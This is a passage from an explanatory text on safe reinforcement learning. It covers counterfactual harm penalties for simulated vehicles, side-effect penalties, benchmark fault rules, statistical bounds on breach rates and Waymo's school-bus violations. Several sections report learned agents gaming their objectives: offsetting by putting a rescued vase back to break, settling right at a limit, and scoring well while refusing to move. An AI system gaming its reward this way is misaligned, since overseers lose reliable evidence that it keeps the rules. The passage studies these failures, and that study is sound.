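As before, the learner breaks the rule when $g(s) > 0$, and $\xi$ stands for random events such as gusts. Here $g$ is the number of metres by which a drone is inside a forbidden zone, and it is negative outside. From state $s_t$, the learner's worst future breach is

$$G_\pi(s_t,\xi) = \max_{\tau > t}\, \gamma^{\tau - t} g(s_\tau),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $G_\mu(s_t,\xi)$ is the worst breach if the default policy $\mu$ takes over at $s_t$ and meets the same gusts. The counterfactual harm at $s_t$ is the average excess:

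$$H(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max\big\{0,\; G_\pi(s_t,\xi) - \max\{0,\, G_\mu(s_t,\xi)\}\big\}\Big].$$

For a single run, the harm works out as follows:

| Learner's worst breach | Default's worst breach | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 3 m | 0 |
| 3 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| 3 m | none (5 m outside the zone) | 3 m |
| 1 m | 3 m | 0 |
| none (1 m outside) | none (5 m outside) | 0 |

The inner maximum keeps the default's safety margin out of the calculation. Without it, the learner in the last row would be charged with 4 metres of harm for staying outside the zone by a smaller margin than the default. The outer maximum prevents the learner from using credit from one run to offset a breach in another.

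Training aims for zero harm in every episode. If the default would have kept the rule, the harm equals the size of the learner's breach. The method therefore differs from a plain penalty only where the default would have broken the rule.

### Why averaging can hide harm

Vaskov and colleagues adapted their definition from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), which compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but half of those killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it. The second treatment therefore harms 10% of patients, while the first harms nobody.

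Avoiding harm can also mean giving up little benefit. In a model of doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%.

Vaskov and colleagues also tested an averaged penalty, the *clipped conditional average treatment effect*, or CCATE:

$$\text{CCATE}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\xi[G_\pi(s_t,\xi)] - \max\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_\xi[G_\mu(s_t,\xi)]\}.$$

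For example, a gust might be equally likely to come from the east or the west. The default policy ends up 2 metres inside the zone in an east wind and exactly on its edge in a west wind. The learner does the reverse. Both have an average worst breach of 1 metre, so CCATE is zero. Comparing them wind by wind gives a harm of 2 metres in the west wind and none in the east, or 1 metre on average.

CCATE takes less computation, because a neural network can learn the default's average breach in advance. An even looser condition requires only that the learner's breach, averaged over all starting states, be no larger than the default's. A learner can meet this condition by preventing some collisions that the default could not avoid and causing others that the default would have avoided.

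### The algorithm

One round of training goes as follows:

1. The learner acts for 24 steps in each of several thousand simulated copies of the task. The program records the states, breaches and random events.
2. At every state the learner visited, the program starts a replay with the default policy in control and the same random events. The replay lasts five steps for the rover and four for the tractor-trailer.
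3. A neural network estimates the default's worst breach after the replay ends. Working backwards from there, the program keeps the larger of the present breach and the discounted worst breach still to come.
4. The program estimates the learner's worst breach in a similar way and applies the harm formula.
5. It carries the largest harm back through the episode, so that an early decision bears the cost of harm that appears later.
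6. PPO changes the policy to raise reward minus weighted harm. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight, and the networks then learn from the new data.

The replay is short, only 2.5 seconds for the rover, so the network's estimate has to cover any later breach. Late breaches can be common. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses simulated alternative runs to infer unwritten rules. In its tests on a running robot with a position limit, none of the selected alternatives broke the limit at the first step, but 83% had by the last.

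### The rover and the tractor-trailer

The rover had to drive round a U-shaped corridor and stop at a goal without leaving the corridor or hitting the obstacle in the middle. Tyre grip varied at random from 0.3 to 1.0, roughly the range from snow to dry asphalt.

In the other task, a lorry had to park its trailer without hitting anything. The trailer's wheelbase varied at random, and the learner could not observe it. The default policies were the two hard-braking ones described earlier, and the lorry's default policy also held its wheels at their current angle.

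Vaskov and colleagues compared ten constraints, training a learner under each with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. Four learners trained only from "safe" starts, at rest. The other six also trained from moving starts, including some from which the default would break the rule. The tests used 20,000 random starts from this wider range.

In the table, "breaches" is the share of runs in which the learner broke the rule, and "success" is the share in which it reached the goal safely. Both are calculated only over runs in which the default would have kept the rule. "Harm" is the share of all runs with any harm, including those in which the learner made an unavoidable breach worse.

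| Constraint | Training starts | Rover: breaches | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Trailer: breaches | Trailer: success | Trailer: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps in breach | safe | 4% | 95% | 6% | 7% | 90% | 18% |
| Total clipped breach | safe | 7% | 93% | 9% | 10% | 89% | 20% |
| Worst breach | safe | 7% | 92% | 10% | 9% | 90% | 18% |
| Chance of a breach | safe | 4% | 96% | 5% | 6% | 91% | 16% |
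| Average worst breach no larger than the default's | all | 4% | 96% | 6% | 20% | 79% | 23% |
| Average chance of a breach no larger than the default's | all | 3% | 97% | 4% | 7% | 92% | 19% |
| CCATE, size of breach | all | 3% | 97% | 5% | 8% | 90% | 14% |
| CCATE, chance of a breach | all | 2% | 89% | 3% | 7% | 92% | 18% |
| Harm, size | all | 4% | 96% | 5% | 6% | 93% | 11% |
| Harm, chance | all | 1% | 99% | 2% | 7% | 93% | 17% |

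Harm constraints gave the best results on both tasks. Penalising the chance of harm worked best for the rover, and penalising the size of the harm worked best for the tractor-trailer. Vaskov and colleagues explain that zero harm in the parking task could require exactly the maximum braking, which a policy that samples its actions from a bell curve rarely produces. The rover could also avoid harm by steering towards the centre.

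A learner that only has to match the default's average breach can still break the rule in runs that the default would have completed safely. In the parking task, it did so in 20% of those runs.

The comparison with CCATE is the fairest test of replaying individual runs, because both methods used the same training starts and the same default. On the parking task, replaying runs reduced the share of harmful runs from 14% to 11% when both penalties measured size, and from 18% to 17% when both measured chance. On the rover, the share stayed at 5% for size and fell from 3% to 2% for chance. These gains are modest, and the one-point differences could be luck, since the published tables give one figure per method with no spread across training runs.

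Comparing methods by the harm they cause favours one trained to reduce harm, but the learner penalised for the size of harm also had the fewest and least severe collisions of any kind in the parking task. The extra computation lengthened training by only 5% for the rover and 25% for the tractor-trailer.

The experiments don't include a shield, or a learner trained from the wider range of starting states with a plain penalty and a cap on the penalty's weight. Both would have been useful comparisons, and the cap might have been a simpler way to control the runaway weight.

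### Replaying the same random events

Both experiments relied on a simulator that could return to any state and repeat the same random events. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the underlying idea as a "twin network", in which the real and imagined worlds share their random influences. On a real road, nobody has a full record of those influences. An engineer might infer the grip of the tyres from how a car slid, but many different gusts and bumps could explain the same slide. The full formula allows for this by averaging over the events that fit what was observed, but the experiments did not test that version.

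The trained policy does not need replay in use, so the designer can confine replay to the simulator. The policy's success on the road then depends on how closely the simulator resembles real roads.

Other people make the replay harder to define. If the default brakes earlier than the learner did, a pedestrian might speed up or wave the car on. A replay that repeated her recorded footsteps would then be wrong, so the simulator would need a model of how she decides. Both experiments had only one agent, and Vaskov and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work.

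Few researchers seem to have built on the method so far. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite it and estimate harm from recorded data instead of a simulator. Their main measure, the harm rate, is the probability that an action gives a person a worse outcome than a reference action would have. They subtract a multiple of this rate from the outcome and train on the adjusted data. In their example with four patients, giving everyone surgery at both stages yields a total outcome of 30 and a harm rate of one half. Giving everyone surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm rate.

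Recorded data cannot fully determine this rate, because no patient receives both treatments at the same moment. Li and colleagues fill the gap by assuming a correlation $\rho$ between a person's two possible outcomes. If surgery improves the average outcome by 1 point, and outcomes under each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, their formula becomes

$$\text{harm rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1}{\sqrt{2 - 2\rho}}\right),$$

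where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\rho = 0.9$, surgery harms about 1% of patients. With $\rho = 0$, it harms about 24%. The data fit both values equally well, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. Their measure also compares outcomes one step at a time. It would miss a collision several seconds after a bad decision unless the designer built that delay into the outcome.

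### Side effects and interference

Researchers had already used default behaviour to address a related problem, in which a robot damages things its designer forgot to mention. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty for how far the world has moved from a baseline state. One of their measures is the average loss in the learner's ability to reach other states. Breaking a vase, for example, makes every state with an intact vase unreachable.

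Using the starting state as the baseline can lead to *interference*, in which the learner blocks changes it did not cause. In a small simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner while the learner walks to a goal elsewhere. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so with this baseline and a penalty for lost reachability, the learner took the dish off the belt. If the baseline is instead what would happen if the learner did nothing, the diner eats the sushi in both the baseline and the actual world, so the learner has no reason to intervene.

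Using inaction as the baseline can cause *offsetting*. In another test, the learner earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then put it back to break, because it would have broken if the learner had done nothing. Restarting the comparison at each step removes that incentive but can also remove good ones. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that opens a door on its way to a shop, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The step-by-step penalty penalises the learner for opening the door whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. Vaskov and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because it uses what the learner does next, so it counts no harm if the learner closes the door and the vase survives.

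The 2020 paper also gives a test for interference, which drops the task reward and scores the learner on the side-effect term alone. If some policy then scores better than the baseline policy, the learner has an incentive to interfere. The harm penalty passes this test because the baseline policy always has zero harm and no policy can have less.

A plain state restriction can fail when the learner did not cause the breach. A trading algorithm penalised for every disorderly market, whatever the cause, might buy heavily to hold up prices that other traders are pushing down, which could itself be market manipulation.

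### Objections to relying on a default

Krakovna and colleagues want the default to represent what would happen anyway, even if that is bad, while Vaskov and colleagues want it to be a safe policy. If a car's default is to stay in the garage, any collision it has on the road counts as harm, which measures the difference the car's presence made. If the default is to brake hard, a collision that braking could not have prevented does not count, so the measure is how far the car fell short of careful driving.

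People can also disagree about the default in a particular case. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an automated car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. The system allows its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into a safety fence without warning him. The crash injures Bob, but less than carrying straight on would have. Bob says that with a warning he could have swerved round the vehicle, and compared with that default the car harmed him.

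Beckers and colleagues compare the result with a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action, and use Halpern's test of causation. This shows exactly what the two sides disagree about in Bob's case, but doesn't settle it. It also addresses another weakness of comparing with a default action, where following the default can never count as harm. A doctor may follow clinical guidelines and still cause a rare allergic reaction that is worse than the illness. A car that follows its default and brakes hard in front of a close-following lorry is assigned zero harm under the default-action comparison, even if the lorry hits it. Vaskov and colleagues prefer a default policy for moving vehicles because a default level of wellbeing would require analysing what the vehicle could have achieved.

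A poor default lets the learner avoid penalties for bad conduct. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road whose default is to do nothing. Doing nothing would crash the car at every bend and spill any coffee inside, so the learner isn't penalised for spilling it. With the same default, the harm formula would also leave many crashes unpenalised.

Even a reasonable default leaves some good driving unrewarded. If the default is to brake in a straight line and this would lead to a breach of 3, the learner has zero harm whether its own breach is 3, 1 or 0. The harm penalty gives it no reason to learn to swerve, though the task reward may. In the parking task, however, the learner trained on the size of harm did better than the default about as often as the best of the other learners. A better default would reduce the problem. The designer could also add a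 penalty on the full breach with a small, fixed weight, which would reward improvement without making the harm penalty's weight grow without limit.

A less obvious objection is that the learner can be penalised for bad luck. In the Sugar Notch case, the speeding tram was no more likely than a slow one to be under a falling tree. Replaying the same storm with a slow tram as the default would still blame the fast tram for the harm. Over many storms, the fast tram would be repeatedly penalised for accidents of timing, although it had no more of them than the slow one. A learner in a busy street could face the same problem, because setting off five seconds later than the default changes which pedestrians it meets. This pushes the learner to copy the default's timing for no good reason. CCATE would not penalise the fast tram, since the two trams have the same average risk.

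### Which penalty suits which rule

For an ordinary speed limit, a plain penalty or a mask is enough. A default that eases off the accelerator nearly always keeps to the limit, so the harm equals the breach. The exception is a car that starts above the limit, for which the worst breach is a poor measure. If a driver hands over control at 40 mph in a 30 mph zone, the published algorithm counts the current breach of 10 mph for both the learner and the default, so the learner could stay at 40 mph and the algorithm would count no harm. Vaskov and colleagues allow a sum over time instead of the maximum, which avoids this.

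The case for a plain penalty is strongest when the state is dangerous whatever caused it, as with Ashton's drone over the volcano. Suppose a flight begins in calm air 50 metres from the crater and the default is to hover. When a gale arrives, it carries the drone over the crater under both the default and the learner's policy, so the harm relative to the default is zero. The learner therefore has a reason to move away beforehand only under a plain penalty.

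Richens and colleagues give a general argument for harm penalties. They prove that for almost any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, some change in the environment would make the best policy needlessly harmful, even after retraining. But the proof does not establish how likely such a change is, and its measure of harm depends on a chosen default. The result matters less for a law that forbids the drone from being in a certain position, regardless of who was responsible.

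Because the learner cannot always avoid contact with pedestrians, contact should incur both a harm penalty, with a default that brakes and steers, and a small penalty based on the speed of any impact.

The harm penalty fits caused state restrictions best, because those laws themselves require a cause. For a trading algorithm, the default could be not to trade. In the earlier example, two algorithms each sold 1.2 million shares in a market that became disorderly above a million. A yes-or-no measure of disorder assigns no harm to either algorithm, because the other's sales alone would have made the market disorderly. If $g$ instead measures the number of shares sold beyond a million, the breach is 1.4 million with both algorithms and 0.2 million with either one alone. Each is then responsible for 1.2 million shares of harm, which suits a rule against *contributing* to disorder much better.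 To reflect the requirement that the disorder be foreseeable, the designer could use the averaged comparison, so that an algorithm is not penalised for a coincidence that nobody could have predicted.

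## Judging whether a trained learner keeps the rule

A learner trained under a sensible penalty may still break the rule. Its training record is a poor guide to how often it will, because the policy changes throughout training and usually picks some actions at random to explore. To judge the finished learner, an assessor has to freeze the policy, run it on new episodes, and check its behavior against a rule fixed before testing begins.

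### Setting up the test

A workable procedure for the assessor looks like this:

1. Write down the unsafe set, with its threshold, its exceptions and its margin for measurement error.
2. Fix the conditions: which roads, weather and traffic, how each episode starts and how long it lasts.
3. Test the learner in the form in which people will use it. If it will have a shield on the road, it should have one in the test.
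4. Choose the default policy or fault rule that will decide which breaches were the learner's doing.
5. Decide on the number of episodes, run all of them, and log the state at every step.
6. Report the breaches, together with how much of its task the learner completed.

An assessor who leaves the first and fourth steps until later can make a car that often does 31 mph appear to obey a 30 mph limit by adding a 1 mph margin, or remove collisions from the record by choosing a weak default. The log should also come from instruments and maps that the learner does not use. If both rely on the same out-of-date map, the log will show no violation when the car does 30 mph in a 20 mph zone.

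Suppose episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps and the learner spends $N_i$ of them in breach. Over $n$ episodes,

$$\text{share of time in breach} = \frac{\sum_i N_i}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad \text{share of episodes with a breach} = \frac{\text{number of episodes with } N_i \ge 1}{n}.$$

*SB-TRPO* reports the safety probability, which is one minus the second figure. Severity can be the excess over the speed limit or the speed at impact.

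Four imaginary cars, each making 1,000 trips of ten minutes in a 30 mph zone, show how far these measures can diverge:

| Car | Time in breach | Trips with a breach | Worst excess | Trips with a breach attributed to the car | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does 31 mph for three seconds on every trip | 0.5% | 100% | 1 mph | 100% | 100% |
| Does 55 mph throughout one trip in 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 25 mph | 0.5% | 100% |
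| Takes over at 40 mph on one trip in ten and slows to 30 in three seconds | 0.05% | 10% | 10 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Never leaves the kerb | 0% | 0% | none | 0% | 0% |

Only the severity column shows that the second car is the dangerous one. The third car has a high share of trips with a breach, but it does not look bad when compared with a default that brakes equally hard, which would have been over the limit for just as long.

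### What a clean record proves

If a learner has a probability $p$ of a breach in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A learner that completes 1,000 episodes without a breach could still have a breach rate as high as 0.3%. For a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day, that could mean 300 unlawful trips. Lowering the upper bound to one unlawful trip in 100,000 takes 300,000 trips without a breach.

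The true breach rate may be well below the bound, but a learner that breaks the rule on one trip in 1,000 still has a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 trips without a breach. With one breach in the test, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and with two, to about $6.3/n$. If a developer finds one breach in 1,000 trips and patches the software, the other 999 trips give no bound for the patched version.

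Test trips can easily fail to be independent. A thousand trips down the same simulated street, with the same few pedestrian routes, may amount to only a few dozen different tests. The bound also applies only to one frozen policy under one set of conditions, so it does not carry over to winter roads, the next software release, or a second learner trained by the same method.

### Hidden pedestrians

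Suppose someone steps out from behind a parked vehicle on one trip in 10,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary trips then has a 90% chance of containing no such encounter, so a car that would hit the person every time would probably pass.

The assessor can stage the encounters instead. If the learner avoids the pedestrian in all of 3,000 independent staged encounters, its failure rate in such encounters is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Since the chance of an encounter on any trip is one in 10,000, this implies less than one collision in ten million trips. Supporting the same figure with ordinary trips would take 30 million trips without a collision. However, the staged result depends on the estimate of how often people step out and on how closely the staged encounters resemble real ones.

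Some staged encounters should leave the car unable to stop in time, since some real ones will. The useful result in these is the car's impact speed compared with the default policy's. An easier test, which follows from the stopping formula given earlier, is to log the car's speed past every place where somebody *might* be hidden, whether or not anyone is. A city trip may pass dozens of these places, so evidence about careful driving builds up much faster than evidence about collisions.

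Results from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving, show that ordinary traffic is a weak test of collision avoidance. In *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) tested a baseline "driver" that holds its speed and goes straight whatever is in front of it. On unfiltered scenes, it scored 93.1 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. They then removed most of the scenes that such a driver could handle, and its score fell to 68.6. They also removed scenes in which the recorded human scored badly, often because of labelling errors, and this may have removed some hard situations too.

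### Which collisions count against the learner

Driving benchmarks need a quick way to assign fault, because a program has to score thousands of scenes. One widely used rule comes from nuPlan, which is built on 1,300 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A collision occurs when the outline of the learner's car overlaps another object's. As Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe the rule, the learner is at fault in three cases:

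- it hits something stationary;
- its front hits something that is moving;
- its side makes contact while it is in an intersection or in more than one lane.

One at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle reduces the score for the whole scene to zero. Hitting a traffic cone or similar object halves the score. NAVSIM scores at-fault collisions in essentially the same way.

Both benchmarks need a rule like this because their other road users mostly replay recordings. If the learner brakes where the recorded human did not, the car behind will drive into it, and blaming the learner for that would be unfair. In NAVSIM, no other road user reacts to the learner, and the learner's first plan runs for the full four seconds without revision. In nuPlan's 15-second scenes, simple software can optionally drive the surrounding vehicles.

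The rule looks only at the geometry of the contact, so it can disagree with any reasonable view of who caused the collision:

| Event | At fault? |
|---|---|
| The learner brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits it | no |
| The learner squeezes past a cyclist within its own lane and their sides touch | no |
| The same contact occurs in an intersection | yes |
| A child runs out from behind a van, too close for any car to stop, and the front bumper hits the child | yes |

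The Santa Monica collision, with its contact near a front headlight, would probably count as at fault whatever speed the robotaxi had approached at.

Testing on recordings also introduces errors, because the learner can see only what the recording car saw, and objects can suddenly appear in front of the learner. Dauner and colleagues name this as a limitation of the fault rule. Even replays of the human drivers scored 99 rather than 100 on nuPlan, and 99.4 on NAVSIM's unfiltered scenes. A learner that scores 99 may therefore have no real faults, or as many as the missing point suggests.

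A later version of the score makes more allowances. The Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* describes how developers adapted it for Autoware, an open-source driving system. A car moving at 0.05 m/s or less is never at fault, even if it has stopped across a tramline. Side contact counts only if the car is in more than one lane or partly off the drivable surface, with no separate case for intersections. If the human in the recording failed a check, the learner passes it automatically, except on one measure of comfort. This removes many labelling errors, but it also allows the learner to run a red light where the human did.

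On nuPlan, Dauner and colleagues' planner had at-fault collisions in about 2% of scenes. The planner combines hand-written driving rules with a small neural network trained on human driving, so this is not a reinforcement learning result. The benchmark's score omits all other collisions, so a reader can't tell how many there were. Reports on a learner should give both the at-fault and total counts, because a low at-fault rate with a high total could mean that the replayed traffic fails to avoid the car, or that the car often drives in ways that lead others to hit it.

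The tests are also short. The 2023 evaluation used 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds, which is under five hours of driving. By the $3/n$ rule, a planner with no at-fault collisions in these scenes could still have one every hour and a half in similar traffic. The scenes are harder than average, so this rate would overstate the danger of an ordinary trip, but the evidence is still too weak to justify licensing a driver.

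### Failures and their signs

A learner that is rewarded for speed, and penalized only once it reaches the limit, tends to settle right at the limit. Suppose the limit is 30 mph and the learner's speed varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.3 mph. It will be over the limit half the time if its target is 30 mph, about 2% of the time if its target is 29.4 mph, and about 0.04% of the time if its target is 29 mph. A tall spike just below 30 in a plot of logged speeds is a sign that the learner has settled too close to the limit. A gentle downhill stretch, or a speedometer that reads 1 mph low, will usually push those speeds over it.

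A car that refuses to move has an excellent safety record but completes no trips. nuPlan penalizes the extreme case by giving zero to any planner that makes less than 20% of the human driver's progress. NAVSIM has no such cut-off. By its published weights, a car that stays parked with a clear road ahead could still get about 58 out of 100, because it earns points for avoiding collisions and for comfort.

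Progress measures can also reward speeding. nuPlan scores progress against recorded humans who, as Dauner and colleagues note, often exceed the speed limit. In the weighted part of the score, progress counts for 5 of the 16 points and speed compliance for 4. If everything else is perfect, a car that obeys the limit and makes 90% of the human's progress scores 96.9, while a car that speeds slightly, with full progress and a compliance score of 90%, scores 97.5. NAVSIM leaves speed limits out of its score altogether, after technical problems with the first version of that check, so a high score there is no evidence that a car obeys the limit.

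A learner that misreads which limit applies leaves a different log from one that controls its speed poorly. The log shows long, steady stretches at a speed that would be lawful somewhere else, such as 30 mph in a 20 mph zone, and they begin at a border, a school gate or a change in the timetable. These errors often occur where the map has gaps. Where the map has no limit, Dauner and colleagues' rule-based planner aims for up to 15 m/s, or about 34 mph, which would be speeding on most British town streets. The assessor should therefore drive the learner across every kind of boundary, in both directions, and include roads with missing data.

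The hardest failure to detect is a learner that has adapted to simulated pedestrians who all behave alike. If they always stop at the kerb when a car approaches, the learner has no reason to slow down, and tests in the same simulator will not reveal the problem. An assessor needs to test the learner with pedestrians who behave in ways it has not encountered, such as hesitating, turning back or running. A sharp rise in collisions with these pedestrians indicates the failure. Replayed recordings only partly solve this problem, because a recorded pedestrian who waited for the human driver will also wait for the learner, however fast it approaches.

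### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Checking compliance requires little more than the bus's signals and the car's movement, so the law is close to a simple state restriction with a trigger that the car must recognise. Waymo's robotaxis have broken this law repeatedly. Like the two collisions discussed earlier, these violations are evidence about a deployed system rather than a reinforcement learning method.

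Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December and covering 3,067 vehicles. It had long designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus then drove on because the software classed them as being in its way. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and continued while the stop arm was still out. Police issued 12 related citations for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. No car hit anyone. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix so that the software no longer ranked keeping out of the way above staying stopped.

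So a change in one part of the software made an old feature in another part unlawful. Any clean record from before August would have been worthless as evidence about September.

Violations continued after the fix. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, cited 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. By late January the district had recorded 23, and a spokesperson said the incidents had continued after the December recall (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

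At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo's fix may have worked as intended, but it addressed a different reason for moving off, so the car still broke the rule. An assessor who tested the software without its remote staff would have missed this failure.

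NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 to determine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog report based on the agency's filing.

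The claim that "most" incidents came after the fix is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the fix is much longer. The first known event came about eight weeks before the end of the rollout, and about fifty weeks have passed since the rollout ended. If there had been 20 incidents before and 30 after, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. School holidays and changes in the fleet's mileage would alter that figure. The proper measure is the number of incidents divided by the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus with its signals on, before and after the fix.

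Waymo replied, according to The Straits Times, that its cars have had no citations since March 2026. In January, the company's safety chief described thousands of school bus encounters a week. Even one week of 3,000 encounters without a breach would put the breach rate below 0.1%, but only if every breach came to light. Citations do not reveal every breach because they depend on a camera or a police officer, and the first event on Waymo's own list did not lead to a citation.
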